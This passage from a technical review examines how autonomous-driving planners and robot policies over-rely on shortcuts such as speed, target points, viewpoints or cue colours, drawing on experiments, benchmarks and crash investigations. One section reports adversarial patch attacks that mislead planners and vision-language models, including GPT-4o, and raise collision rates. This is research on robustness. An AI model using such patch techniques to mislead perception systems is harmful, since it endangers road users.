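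Losing a camera does not have to make a model's predictions worse for the rest of the scene. *Visual Implicit Geometry Transformer for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a model that estimates the shape of the surroundings but does not plan. With some or even most of its cameras removed, its predictions stayed consistent in the areas that the remaining cameras covered. A planner that uses such a model still has to treat the uncovered area as unknown instead of empty. Otherwise, it may change lanes into a car that only the missing camera could have shown.

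### When a cue is present but misleading

Suppose a roadside billboard shows a photograph of a stop sign. The image network may produce much the same features for the photograph as for a real sign, because both contain a red octagon. Cues around the octagon, such as the billboard's frame and the absence of a junction, distinguish the photograph from a real sign. If the planner learned to depend on the octagon alone, it ignores those cues and plans to stop on an open road, where the driver behind may not expect it.

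A misleading cue can also stop a planner from braking. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that score a fixed set of candidate trajectories and output the highest-scoring one. None of the tested planners runs a separate safety check on that trajectory.

In a hypothetical case, a planner scores braking at 0.51 and holding speed at 0.49. If a misleading cue changes the features slightly, lowering the braking score by 0.02 and raising the other by 0.02, the planner switches from braking to holding speed. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, this moves the last waypoint from 12.5 to 30 metres ahead.

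Ordinary objects can influence a planner too much even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Guo and colleagues tested this on SparseDrive by removing one detected object at a time and measuring how far the plan moved. They removed each object inside the planner, by replacing the learned numbers that represent it with a neutral value.

On average, an object that could physically affect the car's path had 9.5 times as much influence on the plan as one that could not. But this average hides some frames in which the most influential irrelevant object changed the plan as much as a real cause did. In one frame, the planner depended heavily on several objects off to the side of the road as well as on the car ahead. Without them, its plan was less cautious.

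Removing the irrelevant objects changed the standard open-loop scores by less than 0.1 metres. A developer who looked only at those scores would have little reason to suspect a problem.

Deliberate attacks show how much a misleading cue can change a plan. Earlier research on physical patches, which are printed patterns that mislead a vision model, often targeted object detectors, while more recent experiments also test driving decisions. *PhysPatch* (2025) tested on 100 images whether a patch could make general-purpose models respond as if a speed-limit sign were present. The attack succeeded 35 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, now an old model. This test measured perception, but in a separate test with a stop sign as the target, patches also misled models when the task was to choose the car's next action.

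Bouzidi and colleagues measured the effect on trajectories. They digitally pasted a patch over about half of a nearby vehicle's outline in NAVSIM's camera images. For comparison, they also used a patch with a random texture. The table gives the share of scenes in which the plan led to an at-fault collision.

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Attack patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
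| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |

The random patch is a masking test, because it hides part of the vehicle without imitating anything. It had little effect on three of the planners and a modest effect on DiffusionDrive. The attack patch did far more harm to DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug, so most of the damage to them came from the pattern, not the hidden pixels. Testing only with plain or random patches would have missed this weakness.

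The attack patch's effect also varied widely between planners. It multiplied DiffusionDrive's collision rate by about ten, but raised GTRS-DP's by little more than a percentage point from a much higher starting level. GTRS-Dense had the lowest collision rate with the patch, but an attack that slightly changed the whole front image raised its rate to 25.8 per cent. Doing well against one patch is therefore weak evidence that a planner is generally robust.

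These results probably overstate the risk from a casual attacker. The attacks used full access to each planner and added the patch in software, so it did not have to survive printing, dirt or poor light. *Off the Rails* also placed its patch prominently, on a vehicle near the car. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the attack harder by allowing patches only on billboards and bus-shelter panels, so the attacker cannot choose the best position. NAVSIM commits the planner to one four-second trajectory. On a real road, the planner could correct its plan when the next image arrived, or it could repeat the mistake for as long as the patch stayed in view.

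### Two events on public roads

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that detects the road ahead using only cameras. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating it in October 2024 and upgraded the investigation in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency is concerned about conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect that its view was impaired, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

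By Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the system that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. The upgraded investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

The investigation also raises the question of whether cameras need an independent backup. Tesla began dropping radar in favor of cameras alone in mid-2021. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked the company for its detection distances in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, and for the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Radar does not fail in sun glare as a camera does, so it could still provide evidence when several camera cues disappear together.

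These crashes are consistent with the loss of a valid cue, but they do not show what the planner relied on. Finding that out would require removing parts of the recorded images and rerunning the same software on them.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark, which removed a cue from the road itself. Fortune (2025) describes videos of driverless Waymo taxis that stopped at unlit signals, some in the middle of the intersection.

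Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. During one power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. Requests for confirmation rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for a reply. Waymo then began giving its cars more information about power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

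The power cut both darkened the signals and overloaded the process that was supposed to help the cars cross without them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, although Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog in that process. The event does not show what the planner relied on, because a car that had correctly identified a dark signal could still have stopped to wait for confirmation.

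## What experiments show about the cues driving planners use

Controlled experiments can show what a planner relied on, which the Tesla crashes and the San Francisco power cut cannot. Most have tested cues such as the car's own speed, a supplied route point or the layout of the street, rather than a small image region.

### A planner without cameras

Li tested whether UniAD and similar planners had improved on earlier nuScenes scores because they perceived the road better. The test used Ego-MLP, a small camera-free network that receives only the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and driving command. An earlier camera-free network, AD-MLP, had also received the car's past positions. Li left these out because a human driver, not the model, had produced them.

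The table compares Ego-MLP with UniAD and VAD, with and without ego status. The last column shows how often planned paths hit the edge of the road, a measure that Li added.

| Planner | Input | Displacement error | Collisions | Road-edge collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed and go straight | Ego status | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | Ego status | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Cameras | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
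| UniAD | Cameras and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Cameras | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

Without ego status, UniAD and VAD had about three times the displacement error of Ego-MLP, and more error than simply going straight. With ego status, their error was close to Ego-MLP's. They also hit the road edge less often than Ego-MLP, so their cameras contributed something that the usual scores barely measure.

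Li then checked whether VAD was using its cameras when it had both inputs. Blank images reduced its detection and mapping scores to zero, but its displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Collisions rose from 0.33 to 0.54 per cent, and road-edge collisions from 2.47 to 3.71 per cent. When Li restored the images and halved the speed reported to the planner, the displacement error rose to 3.19 metres.

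A large response to a false speed is not necessarily a fault, because the distance a car covers in three seconds depends on its speed. The small response to blank images is more worrying, although an average over nuScenes understates how much cameras help. Li also gave a simpler camera planner extra training in mapping the road. This cut its collision rate on turns from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent but raised it on straight roads from 0.40 to 0.91 per cent. The overall score got worse because turns make up only 13 per cent of the test scenes.

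The training runs fit the account of how relying on one cue keeps a planner from learning to use another. With ego status as an input, Li's planner reached a low error very quickly, and its bird's-eye-view features were active mainly close around the car, often behind it. Without ego status, those features were active on the road ahead.

### Steering toward a supplied point

Planners trained on fixed recordings completed most of each route in the CARLA simulator, even though small steering errors should have built up over routes of about 1.5 kilometres. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), traced this to target points, which are map positions that mark the route for the planner. They lie in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average.

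One experiment compared two versions of TransFuser, a planner that uses a camera and a laser scanner. One version received the next target point, and the other received only a command such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84 per cent of the route on average and never left it, while the version with commands completed 56 per cent and left the route 0.86 times per kilometre. The 28-point gap in completion is large compared with the variation between training runs, which was 7 to 12 points.

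To see how target points helped, Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane. The planned path then led toward the nearest target point. The expert always drives through these points in the recordings, so a planner can learn to steer toward them. This brings a drifting car back to the centre of the lane.

The same rule is dangerous when the next point lies beyond a bend. TransFuser and another planner, TCP, cut the turn and drove into the opposing lane. In one scene, TransFuser's planned path left the street even though the road map it also outputs was fairly accurate. The planners over-relied on the target point, a valid cue that indicates where the route goes but not the shape of the road in between.

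Part of the fault lay in the design of TransFuser, which averaged its grid of features into a single list of numbers and so discarded much of the information about where things were. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the averaging with an attention mechanism that kept positions. Route completion rose to 93 per cent, and collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from a shifted and rotated camera reduced these collisions to 0.10 per kilometre. A planner's later layers can therefore depend on an easier cue even when its early layers contain the right evidence.

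### Replacing the cameras with memories

On NAVSIM, which leaves out the easiest scenes, a network like Ego-MLP scores only 66.4. Löwens and colleagues asked how much of a high NAVSIM score depends on seeing the current traffic.

Löwens and colleagues started from DrivoR, a camera planner whose image network condenses each frame into 64 tokens, which are lists of learned numbers. One part of the planner proposes trajectories, and another scores them and picks the best. They ran the image network over the training drives and stored its tokens, along with the car's position and heading. At test time they withheld the images and retrieved the tokens for up to ten stored frames from within 20 metres of the car, with at most one frame from each earlier drive. A small network compressed each frame to eight tokens and added where it had been recorded relative to the car. They then trained the planner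 further to plan from these compressed tokens.

On NAVSIM, most memories come from drives several weeks before or after the test scene, so they show none of its current traffic.

The table compares versions of DrivoR that use cameras, memories or neither. All three also receive ego status. NAVSIM v2 adds simulated viewpoints and traffic that reacts to the car. RealEngine and HUGSIM are photorealistic simulators.

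| Test | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 score | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM v2 score | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| HUGSIM score | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Bench2Drive success rate | 30.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |

On NAVSIM v1, the memories recovered 18.2 of the 20.8 points that DrivoR lost without cameras. The score for staying on the drivable surface was 98.5 with memories and 98.9 with cameras, as expected if the memories show the road layout. More surprisingly, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell only from 99.0 with cameras to 98.3 with memories.

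One reason is that, with memories, the planner drives more slowly where traffic is usually dense, and a slow car meets few others in four seconds. Driving more slowly also reduces progress along the route, for which the score fell from 90.0 to 86.0.

Ego status also reveals part of the motion the planner has to predict. Löwens and colleagues found that in most scenes where the planner stopped at a red light or a crossing without seeing it, the recorded car was already braking when the test began. A car at 10 metres per second that keeps braking at 4 metres per second squared stops after 2.5 seconds, so the planner can finish the stop within the test without seeing the light.

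Replacing the memories with a detailed road map gave a score of 86.6, so road layout accounts for most of the gain. The rest may come from regularities such as how busy a place tends to be. DrivoR memorising the test streets during training is an unlikely explanation, because the camera version's NAVSIM v2 score in Pittsburgh rose from 39.0 to 42.7 after all Pittsburgh drives were removed from the training set.

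Bench2Drive is much harder to drive from memory. Each route starts with the car standing still, so the initial ego status does not indicate the coming manoeuvre, and the routes last much longer than four seconds. With memories, the planner completed 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction. These included all five routes in which a car merges from a slip road, which can be completed by always slowing down before the merge. On the 30 routes with pedestrians or cyclists, it succeeded once, while the camera version succeeded 11 times. The camera version is weak on this test compared with SimLingo, which succeeds on 66.8 per cent of routes, so the gap would probably be wider with a stronger planner.

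In RealEngine, the camera and memory versions scored about the same in open loop but 16 points apart in closed loop on the same scenes. With added road users, the memory version did worse than the version with no scene information, possibly because it had learned to drive as if the street were empty. RealEngine has only 14 base scenes and 21 tests with added road users, so the exact gaps are uncertain. HUGSIM shows that long drives alone do not make a test demanding. Its episodes lasted up to 56 seconds, but its 87 scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes, and using memories lowered the score by only about four points.

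These results show what a planner needs to score well on each benchmark. They are not direct evidence of what the camera version uses, because Löwens and colleagues trained the memory version to work from memories. The camera version might slow at a crossing because it detects a pedestrian, while the memory version slows because that crossing is usually busy, and both can earn the same NAVSIM score. The closed-loop results suggest that the camera version does use information about current traffic, since it drives much better when other road users matter. The risk for developers is that a planner could lose its view of current traffic and still drop less than three points on NAVSIM v1.

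### Planning from text instead of images

Driving models that use language often receive the car's speed, past positions and route as text, and many write out their reasoning before they plan. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the plan depends on that reasoning in *More Than Meets the Eye?*. They built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 real driving scenes with camera images, text inputs and a written explanation of the human driver's path. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, with different parts of this data withheld, and tested each version on 2,800 scenarios.

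| Input and output of the model | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE over 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, all text inputs, written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m |
| All text inputs, no images, no reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m |
| Images and reasoning, no past positions | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m |
| Images and reasoning, no past positions or ego state | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 m |
| Images and reasoning, no text inputs | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m |

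The model without images did as well as the full model. Like Ego-MLP's result, this shows only that a planner can pass the test without images of the road. The researchers then gave the trained full model images from a contradictory scene, and its open-loop score was still 92.36. This is much better evidence about what the model uses, because the model stayed the same and only the images changed.

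The drop without text inputs is harder to interpret. A model can hardly tell how fast the car is moving from a single grid of camera views, so removing the text removes information that any planner would need. The closed-loop score, which depends less on matching one human's speed, fell much less than the open-loop score.

In 300 scenarios, Song and colleagues also gave the model a false velocity by adding a sideways component equal to 10 per cent of the car's speed. The end of the planned path moved by 5.89 metres on average, 2.17 times as far as the added velocity would have carried the car. The model did not correct the plan, although the images still showed the true direction of the road. This version of the model had already been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate plans, but that training had not improved its scores either.

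### A hazard in view and a plan that does not stop

If a planner drives a car into an obstacle, its image network may have missed the obstacle, or the plan may have depended too little on it. Cercola and colleagues distinguished between these explanations using pairs of CARLA scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. The car's recorded motion was the same in both scenes.

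In the 144 scenes with an obstacle, 58.1 per cent of Alpamayo-1.5's sampled plans ran into it. Yet a linear classifier detected whether a scene had an obstacle from the model's visual features with an AUROC of 0.998. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random scene with an obstacle above a random scene without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A classifier's success does not prove that the planner uses the same information, so the researchers also tested whether the planner could brake. They supplied the obstacle's exact position and nudged each trajectory toward a safe stop while the model was generating it, without changing the model's weights. The share of plans that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent. All the remaining collisions were at 8 metres, where a car or truck left no room to stop, so some of the original collisions were unavoidable.

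The failure persisted in closed-loop tests. In reconstructions of real drives, Cercola and colleagues made the car ahead stop at a point it had passed through in the recording. The planner had to brake to avoid the car in 24 scenes. It slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit the car in 13 of them. When the planner was given the stopping position, it did not hit the car in any of the scenes.

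The cameras also had little influence on the plan's speed in more eventful driving. In a second set of 120 clips, with roadworks, dense pedestrian traffic and unusual vehicle behaviour, removing the record of the car's recent motion shifted the plan along the road about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did.

One of the paper's comparisons is less convincing. In 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance correlated at 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object. Most of these objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and none required braking, so a good planner could produce similar numbers.

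Senna, a model that outputs decisions in words, showed a similar failure. It chose to slow down or stop in 12 per cent of cases whether or not an obstacle was present, although its text often mentioned the stopped vehicle.

### Stated reasons and planned paths

A planner's explanation may not show what the planner relies on. Song and colleagues replaced the decision in their model's reasoning with an incompatible one, and the score barely changed. However, the path can change while the score stays the same, and even a harmless change of wording can disturb a model.

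Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested how much a driving model's written reasoning affects the path it plans in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the reasoning and measured the average distance between the paths before and after the edit, then subtracted the distance that a paraphrase of the same reasoning produced. One edit changed the decision, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right, and another deleted the text. They also blanked the cameras to compare the size of the effects.

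| Model and test set | Text deleted | Decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its content. Changing ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. Changing the text's meaning did affect Alpamayo-1.5, but only a fifth as much as blanking the cameras.

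The last column also limits how far Song and colleagues' result generalises. Their model planned equally well with the wrong images, whereas blanking the cameras moved these four models' paths by more than 2 metres on average. Some of that movement may occur because blank images are unlike anything in training, but models clearly differ in how much they rely on images.

Manalu and colleagues then used image-editing software to erase the object that a model's reasoning had named as important. They did this in 104 to 164 cases for each of three models. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, so the text did depend on that part of the image, but the new path did not always match the new reasoning. The paper gives examples of this mismatch but no rate, so the experiment is weak evidence about how strongly the object influenced the path.

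A final test compared the direction each model stated with the side on which its path ended. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM, while Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155, about what chance would produce. The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo-1.5, because a car that nudges left on a road bending right can still end up on the right.

AutoVLA's written reasoning nearly always matches the direction of its planned path, yet changing the decision in the text moves the path little. The text and the path probably have a common cause, which could be the driving instruction the model receives. An explanation can therefore accurately describe what the car will do without reliably showing what the plan depends on.

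### Masking the cause of an accident

Among studies of driving models that use language, Oh and Lee's comes closest to directly testing which image regions affect a model's decisions. They took frames from shortly before real accidents and masked either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object, or a random patch of background. They recorded how often a model changed its choice between stopping, slowing down and keeping its speed. People who took the same test changed their decisions most often when the cause of the accident was masked.

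The models were much less selective. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained without counterfactual explanations, changed its decision in about 46 per cent of cases whether the mask covered the cause, an irrelevant object or background. Training with explanations raised these rates to 52, 55 and 52 per cent respectively, so the model changed its decisions more often but no more selectively. InternVL2-2B was slightly selective, with rates 2 to 5 percentage points higher for the cause than for the other masks.

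The test shows that these models gave the cause of the accident little special weight. Equal rates do not show that a model relies on the background, because a model whose decision changes in nearly half of all cases may be reacting to the mask itself or varying from one run to the next. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs to know how often the decision changes when nothing is masked.

Oh and Lee also found that such training could raise a score without improving a planner's use of evidence. On OmniDrive, a dataset of ordinary driving, training with counterfactual explanations reduced the share of plans that moved at least half a metre sideways from 6.6 to 1.9 per cent. Even where the human driver had moved that far, the share fell from 18.9 to 5.6 per cent. Because most recorded paths are straight, steering less can reduce the average error while making the car less likely to go around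 an obstacle.

### From speed and scenery to image regions

Most of these findings concern inputs other than a small image region. Li, Song, Cercola and their colleagues all found strong dependence on the car's own motion, and the target point in CARLA is a map position. *Driving on Memory* concerns static scenery and provides more evidence about tests than about planners.

Fewer experiments changed one part of the image. In Cercola and colleagues' paired scenes, a relevant region had too little influence on the plan. Oh and Lee masked parts of the image and found little preference for the relevant region. When Manalu and colleagues erased objects, mainly the text changed. None of these experiments found a planner that depends on a small, irrelevant part of the image, as the mailbox planner does. The closest evidence for that comes from the damage attack patches do and from Guo and colleagues'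 removal of objects from SparseDrive.

The findings about speed show that imitation can teach full-size planners to rely on an easy cue and neglect a harder one, and that standard scores can fail to reveal this. The same loss trains the image network, so a planner could likewise learn to rely on brake lights and neglect the shrinking gap to the car ahead.

The experiments provide much less evidence about how common or how strong such dependence on a region is. A mailbox, for example, is much harder to learn as a cue than speed, because it covers a few pixels, looks different from every distance and is missing from most frames. Speed is a single exact number that predicts the next few seconds of almost any drive.

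Strong dependence on speed could even make a planner depend less on any image region. But VAD's small response to blank images does not rule out a large response to a misleading cue, such as braking for a billboard or a false stop sign. Blanking the cameras removes every visual cue at once and leaves the planner with its default behaviour, whereas a misleading cue can push it away from that default.

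Speed also affects how researchers should test image regions. If the car is already braking in a recorded frame, the planner can keep braking from ego status alone, so hiding the lead car's brake lights may not change its plan. A second earlier, before the human driver reacted, it might have needed to see them. A fair test uses frames from before the reaction and keeps the car's recorded motion the same with and without the cue, as Cercola and colleagues did.

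## What robot manipulation adds to the evidence

Researchers have trained robot arms on data containing a known irrelevant visual cue and then separated that cue from the right action, which the driving experiments did not do with a planner. For example, they can record every demonstration of one task with a green cup and every demonstration of another with a purple cup, train a model on both, and then swap the cups. The instruction determines which action is right, and the place where the gripper closes shows which one the robot chose. This kind of test is harder on a road, where several plans may be acceptable in the same scene and a failed test can wreck a car.

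### Crossing tasks and cues

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) defines a visual shortcut using four variables: the task in the instruction (T), the visual information the task requires (U), an irrelevant visual cue (Z), and the action (A).

intended policy: π(A | U, T)

shortcut policy: π(A | U, Z)

The shortcut policy uses the cue in place of the instruction. This works on the training data only if the cue Z carries information about the task T, meaning that their mutual information I(T; Z) is greater than 0.

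If the training data pairs task A with cue A and task B with cue B, a crossed test pairs task A with cue B and task B with cue A. The shortcut rate is the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the instruction. Trials in which the robot goes to the right object and then drops it are failures, but they don't count toward the shortcut rate.

Gerigk and colleagues ran crossed tests in three settings:

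- In the LIBERO simulator, the robot had to pick up a bowl from one of two places. Each task had its own camera viewpoint in training.
- In the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator, the robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or right. The background was brown for one task and white for the other.
- A real ALOHA robot, which has two arms, had to put a cup on a left or right target. The cup was purple for the left target and green for the right. In a second version, a blue towel also lay in the background whenever the cup was purple.

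The table shows some of the results before and after task scrubbing, the paper's remedy. Familiar trials use the pairings from training. π0 and π0.5 are widely used VLAs, SmolVLA is a much smaller one, and SmolVLA-V1 is a variant built on an earlier vision-language model.

| Setting and cue | Model | Shortcut rate | Success, crossed | Success, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, viewpoint | SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
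| LIBERO, viewpoint | π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| LIBERO, viewpoint | π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| RoboTwin, background | π0 | 100% → 0% | 0% → 62% | 94% → 85% |
| RoboTwin, background | π0.5 | 100% → 39% | 0% → 39% | 97% → 57% |
| ALOHA, cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 17.5% → 0% | 57.5% → 87.5% | 95% → 90% |
| ALOHA, cup colour and towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% → 0% | 0% → 100% | 100% → 97.5% |

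Before scrubbing, π0 completed 94 per cent of the familiar RoboTwin trials and followed the background in every crossed trial. A developer who tested only familiar pairings would have seen no sign of a problem.

The ALOHA results are most informative about small image regions. When cup colour was the only cue, SmolVLA-V1 followed it in 17.5 per cent of crossed trials, and adding the towel raised the rate to 100 per cent. A small cue can therefore mislead a policy, but a larger one seems to do so far more reliably. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact rates are uncertain.

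Models trained on the same data also behaved very differently. SmolVLA never took the viewpoint shortcut in LIBERO, although it failed most crossed trials for other reasons. A model built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B often took the shortcut, even though Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the best general benchmark scores of the vision-language models tested. Developers therefore cannot judge the risk from the training data alone.

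Gerigk and colleagues also looked for a sign of the shortcut inside the model that would not require running the robot. Their action margin compares h, the model's action features for a crossed input, with its average features for two familiar pairings:

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

Here c_task comes from the pair that shares an instruction, and c_cue from the pair that shares a visual cue. A positive margin means the features are closer to those for the cue. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate.

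### Making the visual cue harder to use

Task scrubbing adds a small network during training that tries to identify the task from the image features. The total loss is

L = L_action + w · L_task

where L_task is the small network's error and w sets its weight. The small network learns to reduce this error. Before the training signal reaches the image features, the method reverses its sign, so the features change in ways that increase the error.

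The image features still contain the cue after training, since a simple classifier could identify the task from them. Gerigk and colleagues argue that the instruction is easier to learn from because it stays the same during training while the image features keep shifting.

The remedy was least reliable for π0.5. In one of its three LIBERO training runs, the shortcut rate stayed at about 90 per cent. The model's success on familiar trials also fell in both simulators. The tests used only two tasks. The researchers also chose w for each model partly by its results on crossed trials, and a developer who does not know the shortcut could not choose w this way.

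They also tried directly penalising attention to the image. This improved an internal measure, making the instruction dominate the cue in the models' action features, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68 per cent of crossed trials and π0.5 in 79 per cent.

### Breaking the link in the training data

Another remedy is to change the data. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many projects. Recordings from the same project tend to look alike and to differ from those of other projects. The camera view can therefore reveal which project a recording came from, and so which tasks are likely.

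For two equally large datasets that share no tasks or viewpoints, Xing and colleagues derive how strongly the viewpoint predicts the task, on a scale from 0 to 1:

4 / (C + 4)

C adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within each dataset, measured as entropy in bits. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the viewpoint fully determines the task. If each has four tasks and four viewpoints in every combination, C is 8 and the score falls to a third. The viewpoint still identifies the dataset but leaves four possible tasks.

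In a test on a real robot, researchers fine-tuned π0 on one object seen from viewpoint A and another seen from viewpoint B. When the viewpoints were swapped, the model succeeded in 20 per cent of trials. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints raised success to 75 per cent and eliminated the shortcut. The new data included neither of the swapped pairings, so a developer may not need to record every missing combination.

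More variety can also hurt performance. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. MiniVLA, a small VLA, saw its success rate on crossed trials fall to zero.

### Moving the camera and the objects

Stress tests change a familiar scene without first planting a cue. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied seven kinds of change to LIBERO tasks and tested ten models. The table gives success rates for four of the models.

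| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
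| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT often ignores its instructions, so its high score when they are reworded is not good evidence of robustness. On one group of tasks, it did about as well with no instruction. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found that the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90 per cent to zero when objects were moved away from their training positions. π0.5 still succeeded 38 per cent of the time on one group of tasks. When the researchers removed the target object, a robot still closed its gripper on the empty spot.

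Newer models make similar errors. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked four models for a different object in a familiar scene. In 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of simulated trials, the robot went for the object from the original task. On a real robot, π0.5 did so in 80.8 per cent of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2 per cent.

A drop in success does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that both stress tests use scenes unlike the training data, so a model may fail because it generalises poorly. For example, it may misjudge distances from a new camera angle. In a test on another benchmark, CALVIN, Jiang, Tan and colleagues redrew the blocks' positions from the range used in training. The average number of tasks that the model X-VLA completed, out of five, still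 fell from 4.17 to 3.14. Crossed tests give clearer evidence of a shortcut because the model has seen every task and cue before, and the shortcut rate records which mistake it made.

Training on the relevant change can remove much of the weakness. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), training on the same scenes from several viewpoints raised success after camera changes from 16.8 to 79.8 per cent, and adding training to act consistently across views raised it to 87.2 per cent. But a model with a good average can still do much worse on one type of change. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent success on LIBERO-Plus overall and 60.9 per cent after camera changes.

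### Locating an object but reaching elsewhere

A robot that reaches for the wrong place may still have located the right object. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, then tracked π0.5's attention from the object's name to the image. The attention followed the object to its new position, but the arm reached the object in 42 of 200 trials and usually went to the old position.

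The instruction affects π0.5's actions through two routes: one passes through the image features and helps the model find the named object, and the other goes directly to the part that generates actions and can trigger a memorized movement. When the named object had been moved, the unmodified model reached it in 29 of 200 trials under a stricter count. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the objects in their usual places, the model reached the right one in 199 of 200 trials even with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests would not expose the conflict between the two routes.

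Cercola and colleagues found a similar result in a driving model, whose features revealed an obstacle that its planned path ran into. In both cases, the right information was present in the model but had too little effect on the action.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, tested whether π0.5 fails more often on tasks where it relies on irrelevant image regions. They blurred random parts of the camera images, measured how much the model's actions changed, and calculated what share of the most influential regions showed irrelevant things, such as the background. Across 41 simulated tasks, success rates were lower where this share was higher (correlation −0.77). They tried five cut-offs for "most influential", and this was the strongest correlation. In addition, 23 of the tasks were absent from training, so unfamiliarity may have both increased the share and caused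 the failures.

### How far the results apply to driving

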